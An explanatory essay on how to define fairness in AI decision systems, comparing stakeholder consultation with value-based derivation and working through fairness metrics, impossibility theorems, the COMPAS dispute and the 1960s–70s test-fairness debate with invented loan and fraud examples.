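# Defining fairness in AI: by consulting stakeholders or from an account of values

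## The dispute and the fairness metrics it concerns

Fairness in artificial intelligence is a field of research and policy concerned with whether automated systems treat people and groups as they should. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to rank patients for extra care, and cities to check welfare claims. The systems mostly learn from records of past cases, and they can repeat past unfairness or introduce new unfairness. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) describe a medical algorithm, in use from at least 2013, that gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with the same symptoms. As a result, the Black patients got less help, and no one noticed for years.

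To check whether a system is fair, researchers compute numbers, called fairness metrics, from its decisions and outcomes and compare them across groups or people. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, counted more than twenty definitions of fairness from the preceding few years, applied most of them to one loan classifier, and found it fair by some and unfair by others. Mathematicians have proved that several definitions conflict, so a designer cannot satisfy them all, and someone has to choose among them.

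People disagree about how to choose a fairness metric for an AI system. Some favour stakeholder consultation, which means asking those who build, use or are affected by the system what should count as fair, with or without giving them the power to decide. Others would start from an account of values, a stated moral theory of what people are owed, and derive the metric from it.

### The case for consultation

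In January 2021 the World Economic Forum published Raja Chatila's *AI fairness is an economic and social imperative* on its website, a short and unusually direct statement of the consultation view. Chatila is a roboticist at Sorbonne University who chaired an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. The Forum's page lists him as the only author, but a reprint in Pakistan & Gulf Economist (2021) has a second byline with the name missing, "IBM Fellow and AI Ethics Global Leader". The Forum's page on Francesca Rossi lists that as her post, so she is very probably the co-author. A notice under the article attributes its views to the author and not to the Forum.

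According to the article's summary, "The notion of fairness itself is fluid and requires a multi-stakeholder consultation." The body describes fairness as "context dependent" and then states that "The correct definition can only be identified through a multi-stakeholder consultation". In this consultation, those who build and deploy a system hold a discussion with its users and "relevant communities". The article does not specify what happens if they fail to agree.

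At least three claims are tangled up in this, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The mildest claim is that the right definition varies with the application, so a metric that suits lending may not suit medical diagnosis. Hardly anyone denies this, and it is not in itself a reason to consult anybody. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) contains a flowchart that leads from twelve criteria to a suitable metric, and an engineer can work through it alone. Some of the criteria are facts about the system, such as whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a number. But one is whether to emphasise wrongful acceptances or wrongful refusals, which requires a judgement about which mistake is worse. The flowchart shows that a metric can be matched to its context without consultation, but not that the engineer is the right person to make that judgement.

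The article also claims that the right definition can be found only by consulting stakeholders. On this view, stakeholders are like witnesses to an accident. They know things the investigator doesn't, and their testimony is evidence, but they could all be wrong. People who have been through a fraud investigation can say how it affected them, and a designer would be foolish not to ask. But the word "only" makes the claim much stronger, because it implies that neither moral argument nor expert knowledge of how loans affect borrowers could identify the correct definition without consultation. The article gives no argument for this.

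The boldest claim is that consultation makes a definition of fairness right, much as signatures make a contract binding. On this view, there is no separate fact about fairness that the participants could get wrong. Whether agreement can make a definition of fairness right is a question for philosophers of fair procedure.

Whether consultation finds the right definition of fairness or makes a definition right affects how a policy is judged later. Suppose a bank consults its customers, they settle on approving loans at the same rate for every group, and two years later the bank finds that the policy has pushed many poorer borrowers into default. If consultation is a way of finding the right definition, the defaults are evidence that the customers chose the wrong one, but if consultation makes the definition right, the bank was acting fairly all along and has at most a reason to consult them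 again.

In the article, the words "correct" and "identified" suggest that there is a right definition of fairness to be found, while "fluid" suggests that there isn't. The first position is a form of moral realism, the view that moral claims report facts and are true when they get the facts right. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that experts dispute whether ethics has any such ground truth and that nobody building a test of ethical AI can take it for granted. The same applies to anyone who speaks of the correct definition of fairness. On a charitable reading, "fluid" loosely means "context dependent", so that each application has a correct answer and the answers differ. This reading removes the contradiction, but it also gives up the article's boldest claim, that consulting stakeholders makes a definition correct, because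 the answer would be correct before anyone was consulted.

Academic work on consultation tends to be more explicit about the process. *EARN Fairness* (2024) is a framework whose initials stand for explain, ask, review and negotiate. It includes negotiation because stakeholders may want different metrics.

### The case for starting from values

The opposing view also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that each account of values implies a metric, so a designer who knows what people are owed can work out what to measure. The strong form adds that one account is correct, and that once we know which one, there is nothing left to negotiate.

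Buijsman and Veluwenkamp defend something close to the weak form. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, which are specific ways of spelling it out. A designer first asks what purpose the concept serves in the setting at hand and picks the conception that serves it best. She then breaks that conception into measurable parts and defines the metric from them. In their example, a bank that adopts John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off should monitor the metric that most closely tracks the finances of the worst-off group. In simulations of lending, loans that applicants could not repay did them the most damage. The bank should therefore compare how often each group gets such loans rather than aim for equal approval rates, which left the disadvantaged group worse off in many of the simulations.

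This argument does derive a metric from a moral premise and an empirical one, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think it wrong to expect one metric to capture a concept "always, or even often". They also accept that rival conceptions can lead to different results. To choose between conceptions, they look to the concept's purpose. They expect this discussion to stay difficult and recommend, as a pragmatic matter, that assessors be open about which conception they adopted and why. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that no criterion can be written down for some theories of distributive justice, and that others allow a criterion but leave several ways to measure departures from it. Even the weak form of the claim therefore needs qualifying, because an account of values may imply one metric, several or none.

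The strong form seems to have no published defender, though it has some appeal, since nobody thinks a vote could make it fair to refuse loans on grounds of race. It requires a single correct account of values, a single metric that follows from that account, and enough confidence in both to overrule people who disagree. The literature offers little support for any of these. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes "fairness" in computer science as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas whose demands philosophers still debate. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* examines six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, among them that it relies on irrelevant traits, that it demeans people and that it compounds past injustice. It finds none of them complete. For instance, lack of control over a trait explains why it is wrong to penalise disability but not why it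 is wrong to penalise religion.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, acknowledges that people understand fairness in many ways but identifies a core that ethical and legal concepts of fairness share: all human beings have equal moral status and a right to equal respect, concern and protection before the law. This core is the closest thing to common ground. It rules out a good deal, but it doesn't determine which metric to use, because someone who wants equal approval rates and someone who wants equal error rates can both appeal to it in good faith.

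Without the strong form, the two camps are closer than they seem. Someone who thinks that values imply metrics can still let a consultation choose the values, and people in a consultation can still argue from values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the designer's task as weighing stakeholders' utility, human values, people's perceptions of fairness and the law together, which gives both consultation and an account of values a role. Understanding the options requires knowing the metrics themselves.

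### Four kinds of case

An imaginary bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 born in the country and 100 immigrants. Software predicts who will repay, and the bank lends to those people. In this example, we also know whether every applicant would have repaid a loan, which no real bank could know. Each applicant therefore falls into one of four cells, based on the prediction and the true outcome, in a table called a confusion matrix.

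| | Native-born | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| False positives (FP): approved, would default | 12 | 8 |
| False negatives (FN): refused, would repay | 12 | 8 |
| True negatives (TN): refused, would default | 28 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property being predicted. Here it is the share who would repay, (TP + FN) / total, which is 60% for the native-born and 40% for immigrants. These rates describe the people in the table but don't explain why the groups differ. Past discrimination in hiring could produce the whole gap.

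"Positive" means only that the system predicted the target property. In lending, that property is repayment and a positive brings a benefit, while in fraud detection a positive brings a burden. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the same four cells for a system in which a positive is a welfare applicant whom the model flags for investigation. A false positive is then a person wrongly placed under suspicion. Anyone moving between the two literatures has to check each time whether a positive brings a benefit or a burden.

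The metrics below use only these cells, except for those that involve another feature or a score. The formula for the false positive share comes from Lighthouse Reports, and the others follow Verma and Rubin.

| Metric | Formula | Plain question | Native-born | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (demographic parity) | (TP + FP) / total | What share of the group gets a loan? | 60% | 40% |
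| Conditional statistical parity | The same, among people alike in some relevant feature | What share gets a loan among people with similar credit histories? | 70% long history, 20% short | 70% long history, 20% short |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | Of those who would repay, what share gets a loan? | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of those who would default, what share gets a loan? | 30% | 13% |
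| False positive share | FP / total | What share of the whole group gets a loan and would default? | 12% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Of those who get a loan, what share would default? | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | Of those who get a loan, what share would repay? | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration within groups | Repayers with score s / everyone with score s, which should equal s | Does a score mean what it claims to mean in each group? | 80% at score 0.8, 30% at 0.2 | 80% at score 0.8, 13% at 0.2 |

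One bank, one set of decisions, and the columns agree in some rows and not in others.

### What each metric compares

Statistical parity depends only on a lender's decisions, so it can be checked without finding out who repaid. But it doesn't distinguish careful decisions from careless ones. Verma and Rubin imagine a lender who approves equal fractions of men and women but picks the men at random and the women by the size of their savings. This lender satisfies statistical parity, though few people would call the lender fair.

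Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among applicants who are alike in respects that legitimately affect the decision. In the invented bank, 80 of the native-born applicants have a long credit history and 20 a short one, while 40 of the immigrants have a long history and 60 a short one. The bank approves 70% of people with long histories and 20% of people with short ones, whatever their origin, so it approves 60% of native-born applicants and 40% of immigrants overall. It satisfies the metric if credit history is a legitimate reason for treating people differently, which the metric itself cannot test. Verma and Rubin trained a standard classifier on real data from 1,000 German loan applicants. It predicted good credit for 81% of married or divorced men and 75% of married or divorced women. When they compared applicants alike in age, employment, credit history and the amount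 requested, the gap reversed, with figures of 46% for men and 49% for women.

Equal opportunity and the false positive rate both depend on what people would actually do. In lending, equal opportunity compares the share of good borrowers in each group who get loans. It is appealing there because good borrowers have the strongest complaint if the bank turns them away. In fraud detection, innocent people have the strongest complaint. They are the negatives, so the relevant metric is the false positive rate, which measures how many of them are wrongly flagged.

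It is not always obvious whether a false positive helps or harms the person concerned. In the German data, 70% of the men with bad credit were wrongly predicted to have good credit, compared with 55% of the women with bad credit. Verma and Rubin call this an advantage for the men. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp treat a loan that the borrower cannot repay as the worst outcome for applicants, and on that reading the men are worse off. The figures are the same on both readings, so whoever uses the metric must decide whether a loan granted by mistake benefits or harms the borrower.

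The false discovery rate and predictive parity both concern the people the system has selected. Predictive parity requires the share of correct selections to be equal across groups. The false discovery rate is 100% minus that share, so when one is equal across groups, the other is too. A lender has an interest in this equality because if approved immigrants repaid more often than approved natives, the bank would seem to be holding immigrants to a stricter standard.

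Calibration within groups applies the same idea to a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose the invented software gives every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the bank lends to those with 0.8. Among them, 80% would repay in both groups, matching the score. Among people with a score of 0.2, however, 30% of the native-born would repay and only 13% of the immigrants, so the score is too low for the native-born and too high for the immigrants. Predictive parity doesn't detect this because it excludes people the bank refused. Verma and Rubin found a similar problem in the German data, where they judged the scores well calibrated for both sexes only from 0.6 upward.

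The false positive share differs from the false positive rate only in its denominator, which is everyone in the group, including good borrowers. The share equals the rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which gives 30% × 0.4 = 12% for the native-born and 13.3% × 0.6 = 8% for immigrants. If base rates differ, a system with equal false positive rates above zero will have unequal false positive shares. In a fraud check, equal shares mean that every community has the same number of wrongful investigations relative to its size, while equal rates mean that an innocent person faces the same risk of being investigated whichever community she belongs to.

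The metrics also differ in whether a real institution can compute them. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate statistical parity from its decisions, and the false discovery rate and false positive share once its borrowers have repaid or defaulted. Equal opportunity, the false positive rate and the base rate also depend on whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank has to estimate. Verma and Rubin warn that most of the useful statistical metrics assume verified outcomes.

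### Had the applicant belonged to another group

Counterfactual fairness cannot be read off a confusion matrix. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person in group a with features x:

P(d(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(d(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

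G is the person's group, X is her other features, and d(b) is the decision she would get if her group had been b. The terms after the vertical bar describe her as she actually is.

To work this out, an analyst first needs a causal model, a diagram of which features influence which. She uses the person's record to infer the background facts that don't depend on the group, changes the group, updates every feature downstream of it, and runs the decision again. Verma and Rubin tested a cruder, separate definition by changing only the applicant's sex, and the prediction changed for 8.8% of applicants. The counterfactual test can give a different result. An immigrant to the invented country may have a short credit history because she arrived five years ago. If she had been born there, she would probably have had a long one, and the bank would have been more likely to lend to her. So the bank that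 satisfies conditional statistical parity can fail counterfactual fairness, and the main question is whether credit history counts as a legitimate reason for the decision or as one of the ways origin affects the decision.

Group statistics cannot establish whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) disputes a claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. He argues that parity concerns probabilities across groups, while counterfactual fairness is a causal claim about individuals, and that for any predictor that satisfies parity, one can construct a causal model that fits all the data but in which the predictor is counterfactually unfair. An analyst who uses counterfactual fairness therefore relies on a causal model that the data alone cannot confirm. She can still calculate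 a number, such as the "Unfairness Score" described in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), which is the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information had been different.

### How large a gap is unfair

Strictly speaking, "parity" and "equal opportunity" are conditions, and the metric is the size of the departure from them. Groups are almost never exactly equal, so somebody has to set a tolerance. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* requires the difference between the largest and smallest group values to stay below a threshold t. Choosing t is a further value judgement, often made without comment. In the German data, Verma and Rubin treated a gap of three percentage points as minor and a gap of six as a failure, without naming a cut-off.

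*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio may matter. The invented bank's false positive shares, 12% and 8%, are four points apart, and one is 1.5 times the other. If both fell to a tenth of their size, the difference would shrink to 0.4 points but the ratio would stay the same. A regulator who tolerates gaps of up to one point would fail the bank with the original shares and pass it with the lower ones, while one who tolerates ratios of up to 1.25 would fail it in both cases.

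## Mathematical proofs that fairness metrics conflict

The invented bank satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity, both at 80%, but its false positive rates were 30% for the native-born and 13% for immigrants. No change to the software could have closed that gap while keeping the other two figures at 80%, because those figures and the base rates together determine the false positive rate.

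### The identity behind the conflict

A city might use software to flag welfare claims for fraud investigation. In a group of N people, a share p commit fraud (the base rate). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fraud cases that the software flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct. Equal opportunity compares TPR across groups, and predictive parity compares PPV.

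The group contains p × N true cases, and the software catches TPR × p × N of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − p) × N innocent people. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of innocent people gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published this identity with 1 − FNR in place of TPR, where FNR is the share of true cases missed. The identity follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any system, including a human caseworker. Here it is for two groups with different base rates and the same PPV and TPR.

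| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases (base rate 50% and 20%) | 500 | 200 |
| True cases caught (TPR 60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (PPV 80%) | 375 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| Innocent people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person in group B. The factor of four is the ratio of the two groups' odds of being a true case, p/(1 − p), which are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

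The city could equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's to 15%, which means wrongly flagging 120 people there, but then half the flags in group B would be wrong. Keeping 80% of them correct at that rate would take 480 correct flags, and group B has only 200 fraudsters. The city could instead lower group A's rate to 3.75% and keep 80% of flags correct, but then it would catch only 75 of the 500 fraudsters in group A.

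Two exceptions follow from the formula. If the base rates are equal, the odds are equal and the conflict disappears. It also disappears if PPV is 100%, because then nobody is wrongly flagged in either group. People usually call this second exception perfect prediction, although a yes-or-no system may still miss true cases, provided that it misses the same share in each group.

### The COMPAS dispute

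Chouldechova wrote the paper in response to a public argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were nearly twice as likely as black ones to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and a separate group of researchers showed that it was well calibrated.

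Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 black and white defendants and confirmed both sets of findings. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The odds of reoffending were therefore 1.04 and 0.64, so even with equal PPV and TPR, black defendants would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of the black reoffenders high risk. Some critics had objected that ProPublica's threshold for "high risk", a score of 4 out of 10, was too low, but the imbalance persisted at a threshold of 7.

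The two sides therefore agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about which equality a defendant is entitled to. The consequences of a high-risk rating matter to that question. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the rates in the table above and an extra twelve months for a high-risk rating, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve 1.35 months more on average than their counterparts in group B. If a high-risk rating brought help with finding work instead, the same gap would favour group A.

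The base rates are also open to challenge. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, notes that the COMPAS analysis had to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and because of the identity, that part of the gap also affects the error rates.

### The same conflict in risk scores

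Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They started from three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who truly have the property get the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires that people who lack the property get the same average score in each group.

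A short proof, close to one in Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, needs only averages. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's base rate p. Let a be the average score of the people who have the property and b the average score of those who lack it. The group's average is then also p × a + (1 − p) × b, and so

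p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

The balance conditions require a and b to be the same in both groups, so the right-hand side is the same too, and the base rates must be equal. The rearrangement fails only if a is 1, which forces b to be 0. Everyone with the property then scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Stewart and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two groups of three people. In the first, two people have the property being predicted and everyone scores 2/3. In the second, one person has it and everyone scores 1/3. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but someone without the property scores twice as high in the first group as in the second.

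Calibration demands accuracy as well as equal treatment, and accuracy may not be a matter of fairness. Stewart and colleagues therefore replace calibration with a milder condition, base rate tracking, which allows a system to overestimate everybody's risk as long as it overestimates every group's by the same amount. The conflict remains, with the same two exceptions, whether one compares differences or ratios. They also mention a way to avoid it from earlier work by Reich and Vijaykumar, which is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates for the decisions based on it. This is possible, but Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions, so if base rates are unequal, the decisions' PPV will differ between the groups unless nobody is wrongly flagged.

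Statistical parity also conflicts with the other metrics. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) give short proofs for every pair among the general forms of three metrics: statistical parity (scores have the same distribution in each group), equal error rates (scores have the same distribution in each group among people with the same true outcome), and calibration (a given score means the same thing in each group). When base rates differ, a score can satisfy statistical parity and equal error rates only if it carries no information about the outcome, and it can satisfy equal error rates and calibration only if it predicts perfectly. No score can satisfy both statistical parity and calibration, because if scores had the same distribution and the same meaning in both groups, the base rates would have to be equal.

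Statistical parity also makes some mistakes unavoidable when base rates differ. If the city flagged 35% of each group in the fraud example, it would miss at least 150 true cases in group A and wrongly flag at least 150 people in group B. For any share flagged equally in both groups, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 30 percentage points, the gap between their base rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the general result that, with unequal base rates, any classifier that satisfies statistical parity must make large errors in at least one group.

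### What the proofs leave open

When base rates differ and prediction is fallible, whoever deploys a system has to leave at least one of these gaps open and so has to choose which. It would be a mistake to infer that narrowing one gap always widens another. Suppose the city gets better data, and its software now catches 90% of true cases in both groups with 90% of its flags correct. It wrongly flags 50 of the 500 innocent people in group A and 20 of the 800 in group B, or 10% and 2.5%. The gap in false positive rates has shrunk from 11.25 points to 7.5, and TPR and PPV are still equal across groups. (The ratio is still four to one.)

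The theorems also concern exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved an approximate version, in which a system that comes close enough to meeting all three conditions must also come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. But Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined tolerances that a practitioner might accept, such as five percentage points, and found far more room to satisfy fairness metrics together than the exact theorems suggest.

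The fraud example leaves some of this room. Suppose the software catches 225 of the 500 true cases in group A and wrongly flags 40 people, while in group B it catches 100 of the 200 true cases and wrongly flags 25 people.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 45% | 50% | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 84.9% | 80% | 4.9 |
| False positive rate | 8% | 3.1% | 4.9 |

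An auditor with a five-point tolerance would pass the system on all three metrics, even though the base rates are 30 points apart. But the software catches fewer true cases than before. An innocent person in group A is also still more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation, so an auditor who compared ratios might well fail the system.

Bell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the false positive rate, false negative rate and overall accuracy must all be close across groups. With a tolerance of γ and a base-rate gap of ε, the feasible share of all combinations of the two error rates is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². This share is 75% for a five-point tolerance and a 20-point gap, but it includes systems that are wrong most of the time. Bell and colleagues found no such formula with PPV in place of accuracy, so they counted solutions by computer. They also tested 16 prediction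 tasks from five real datasets to see whether one could select a given share of people, 30% of them wrongly, and keep the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV close across groups.

The answers varied. A solution existed at every selection size for men and women in a set of Taiwanese loan records, where base rates were 3.3 points apart. For men and women in a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, where the gap was 45 points, a solution existed only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. There was none for rural and urban pupils taking a German exam in Ukraine, where the gap was 18.4 points. There was also none for boys and girls taking the Ukrainian-language exam, although their base rates, 10.7% and 4.3%, were only 6.4 points apart. The identity helps explain this last result because it depends on odds, and the boys' odds were nearly three times the girls'.

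In these experiments, the program that searched for solutions had access to everyone's true outcome, so it could pick whichever correct and incorrect cases made the rates match. The experiments show that a suitable selection exists, but not that software could find it in advance from an applicant's file.

Smola and Smola show how closely yes-or-no decisions can come to having both equal selection rates and equal true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) across groups. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, a measure of how informative the decisions are. In the fraud example, where base rates differ by 30 points, these gaps must sum to at least 15 points if TPR exceeds FPR by 50 points in either group. When they tested several common methods for removing group information from data, most fell well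 short of what this limit allows, so the limit was not what kept those methods from being fairer or more accurate.

Their main theorem shows that if two groups' data differ at all, a system will always violate some criterion, however many others it satisfies. A criterion here can be almost any numerical comparison between the groups, including ones that nobody would regard as a matter of justice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every system wrongs somebody, but it does undermine the idea that passing enough tests certifies a system as fair.

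Applying a fairness metric also requires choosing which groups to compare. Stewart proves that satisfying a fairness condition across one division of the population can make it impossible to satisfy the same condition across another. Even when a condition holds across two divisions, it may not hold across their intersections. For example, suppose software wrongly flags 20% of innocent black women and innocent white men but no innocent black men or white women. If the four groups are the same size, the false positive rate is 10% for each race and each sex.

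Adjusting the data to make the base rates equal, as the first exception requires, can leave a disparity that doesn't show up in the usual metrics. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then appeared to reach parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study.

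The theorems do not establish who should choose between conflicting metrics, or on what grounds. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation on how to handle conflicts between definitions. Some philosophers argue that there may be less to resolve than it seems, because some of the conflicting metrics are not requirements of fairness.

### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

Psychologists had proved an incompatibility of this kind by 1971. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and federally funded education, and people soon asked whether standardised tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the decade of research that followed, much of which anticipated the recent work on algorithms.

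T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first formal measure of test bias in 1966. Under her measure, a test is biased against a group if a single line, fitted to predict all students' college grades from their test scores, consistently predicts grades that are too low for that group's members. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still shut out many members of a group who would have succeeded. He wanted colleges to admit groups in proportion to the share of each group that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would do well, their admission rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

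Richard Darlington showed in the same year that the two ideas conflict. He rewrote each as a requirement on the correlation between group membership and test score. If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with grades, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with grades, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation between group and score of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, that group should make no difference to the scores of equally able students, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth, that group and score should be unrelated, requires 0. Since a test has only one such correlation, it can meet at most one of these requirements. The first three coincide only if the test predicts grades perfectly or if grades are unrelated to group, which are essentially the exceptions that Kleinberg and Chouldechova found 45 years later. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe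 the translation of Cleary's criterion into correlations holds only for normally distributed data.

Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection* (1973) showed what this meant for applicants by applying several definitions of fairness to the same invented pool. A college has 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. The same prediction line fits both groups, but the minority applicants have lower average scores, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of the majority applicants.

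| Model | What it requires | Minority admitted | Majority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (Cleary) | Admit the highest predicted grades | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Employer's (Guion; Einhorn and Bass) | Same minimum chance of success for everyone admitted | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | Admission rates in proportion to success rates | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal opportunity (Cole) | Same chance of admission for everyone who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
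| Darlington | Highest predicted grades after a chosen bonus for minority applicants | 20% | 20% |

The choice of definition could thus more than quadruple a minority applicant's chances without changing anyone's test score. Cole argued for equal opportunity, the same metric that computer scientists introduced under that name in 2016. She thought colleges would give up little by adopting it. In the least favourable of her five invented cases, 81% of admitted students succeeded under equal opportunity, compared with 88% under the employer's model. She also noticed that equal opportunity puts the burden of a poor test on the college, which has to admit more people from a group whose success the test predicts badly, while the regression and employer's models put that burden on the applicants.

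By then the debate had spread beyond specialists, and *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained four of the models in nontechnical language. In 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, considered requiring equal accuracy across groups, both for people who would succeed and for those who would fail, a condition now known as equalised odds. They rejected it, partly because they mistakenly thought it required equal base rates, but their larger worry was that parity between groups could legitimise the discrimination it was meant to correct. They proposed that institutions instead maximise expected utility and openly count the reduction of disadvantage as a benefit.

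John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, also in 1976, connected the statistical definitions to ethical theories. They contrasted individualism, the view that selection should depend on a person's own merits, with proportional representation, the view that groups are owed a share of the places. They treated Thorndike's criterion as a form of quota. On this view, Cleary and Thorndike disagreed about a moral question that further analysis of test scores could not have settled.

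Work on definitions then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe the halt as almost immediate, which slightly overstates it, since Flaugher was still reviewing the field a year later in *The Many Definitions of Test Bias* (1977). Hutchinson and Mitchell's explanation draws mainly on what the participants wrote. Researchers had hoped for a statistic that would show whether a test was fair, but they had found several that gave conflicting results, with no agreed way to choose between them. Some felt that the definitions distracted from the real problem of how to justify compensating people for disadvantage. Test designers turned to a more manageable task, checking whether individual questions were harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability.

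Institutions still had to select people, and in 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, without prior public debate. The practice, known as race-norming, became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

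## Deriving a fairness metric from a theory of justice

Hunter and Schmidt matched each existing definition of test fairness to an ethical outlook. Later researchers have tried to work in the opposite direction, starting from a view of what people are owed and deriving the number an auditor should compute. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for this in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. They draw on theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share out benefits and burdens. A bank that decides on thousands of loans is also sharing these out, so the researchers judge its decisions by the same theories.

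Their procedure has four components: how much each outcome helps or harms the person affected, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims, and what a just distribution looks like.

### Utility, groups and claims

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes, one for each cell of the confusion matrix, and the analyst gives each a value, or weight, w. Let d be 1 if a person gets a positive decision and 0 if she doesn't, and let y be 1 if she truly has the property being predicted and 0 if she doesn't. The weights carry d and y as subscripts, in that order, so w10 is the value of a positive decision to someone who lacks the property. Her utility is

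u = w11 × d × y + w10 × d × (1 − y) + w01 × (1 − d) × y + w00 × (1 − d) × (1 − y)

Three of the four terms are always zero, so the formula gives the weight for the cell she is in. The analyst then compares average utility across groups.

Whether the invented bank treats the two groups equally depends on the weights, even if its decisions stay the same. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the applicant, a refusal 0 and a default −2. The 100 native-born applicants include 48 who repay and 12 who default, so their average utility is (48 − 24)/100 = 0.24. The 100 immigrants include 32 who repay and 8 who default, so theirs is 0.16. If a default is worth −4 instead, both groups average 0 and the bank is treating them equally. At −6, the native-born do worse, averaging −0.24 against the immigrants' −0.16.

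The analyst also has to choose which groups to compare. Baumann and colleagues limit the comparison to socially salient groups, such as those defined by gender or race, and require that membership plausibly has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. They intend this to exclude accidental correlations, which an auditor will always find if she compares enough groups. These restrictions don't help with inequality within a group, which a group average can hide.

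The third component is the claim differentiator, the feature that gives some people a stronger moral claim to a benefit than others. The analyst compares only people who are alike in this feature. If the bank's claim differentiator is whether an applicant would repay, the analyst compares the 60 native-born applicants who would repay with the 40 immigrant applicants who would. A loan is worth 1 to them and a refusal 0, so both groups average 0.8, and the bank passes no matter how bad a default is.

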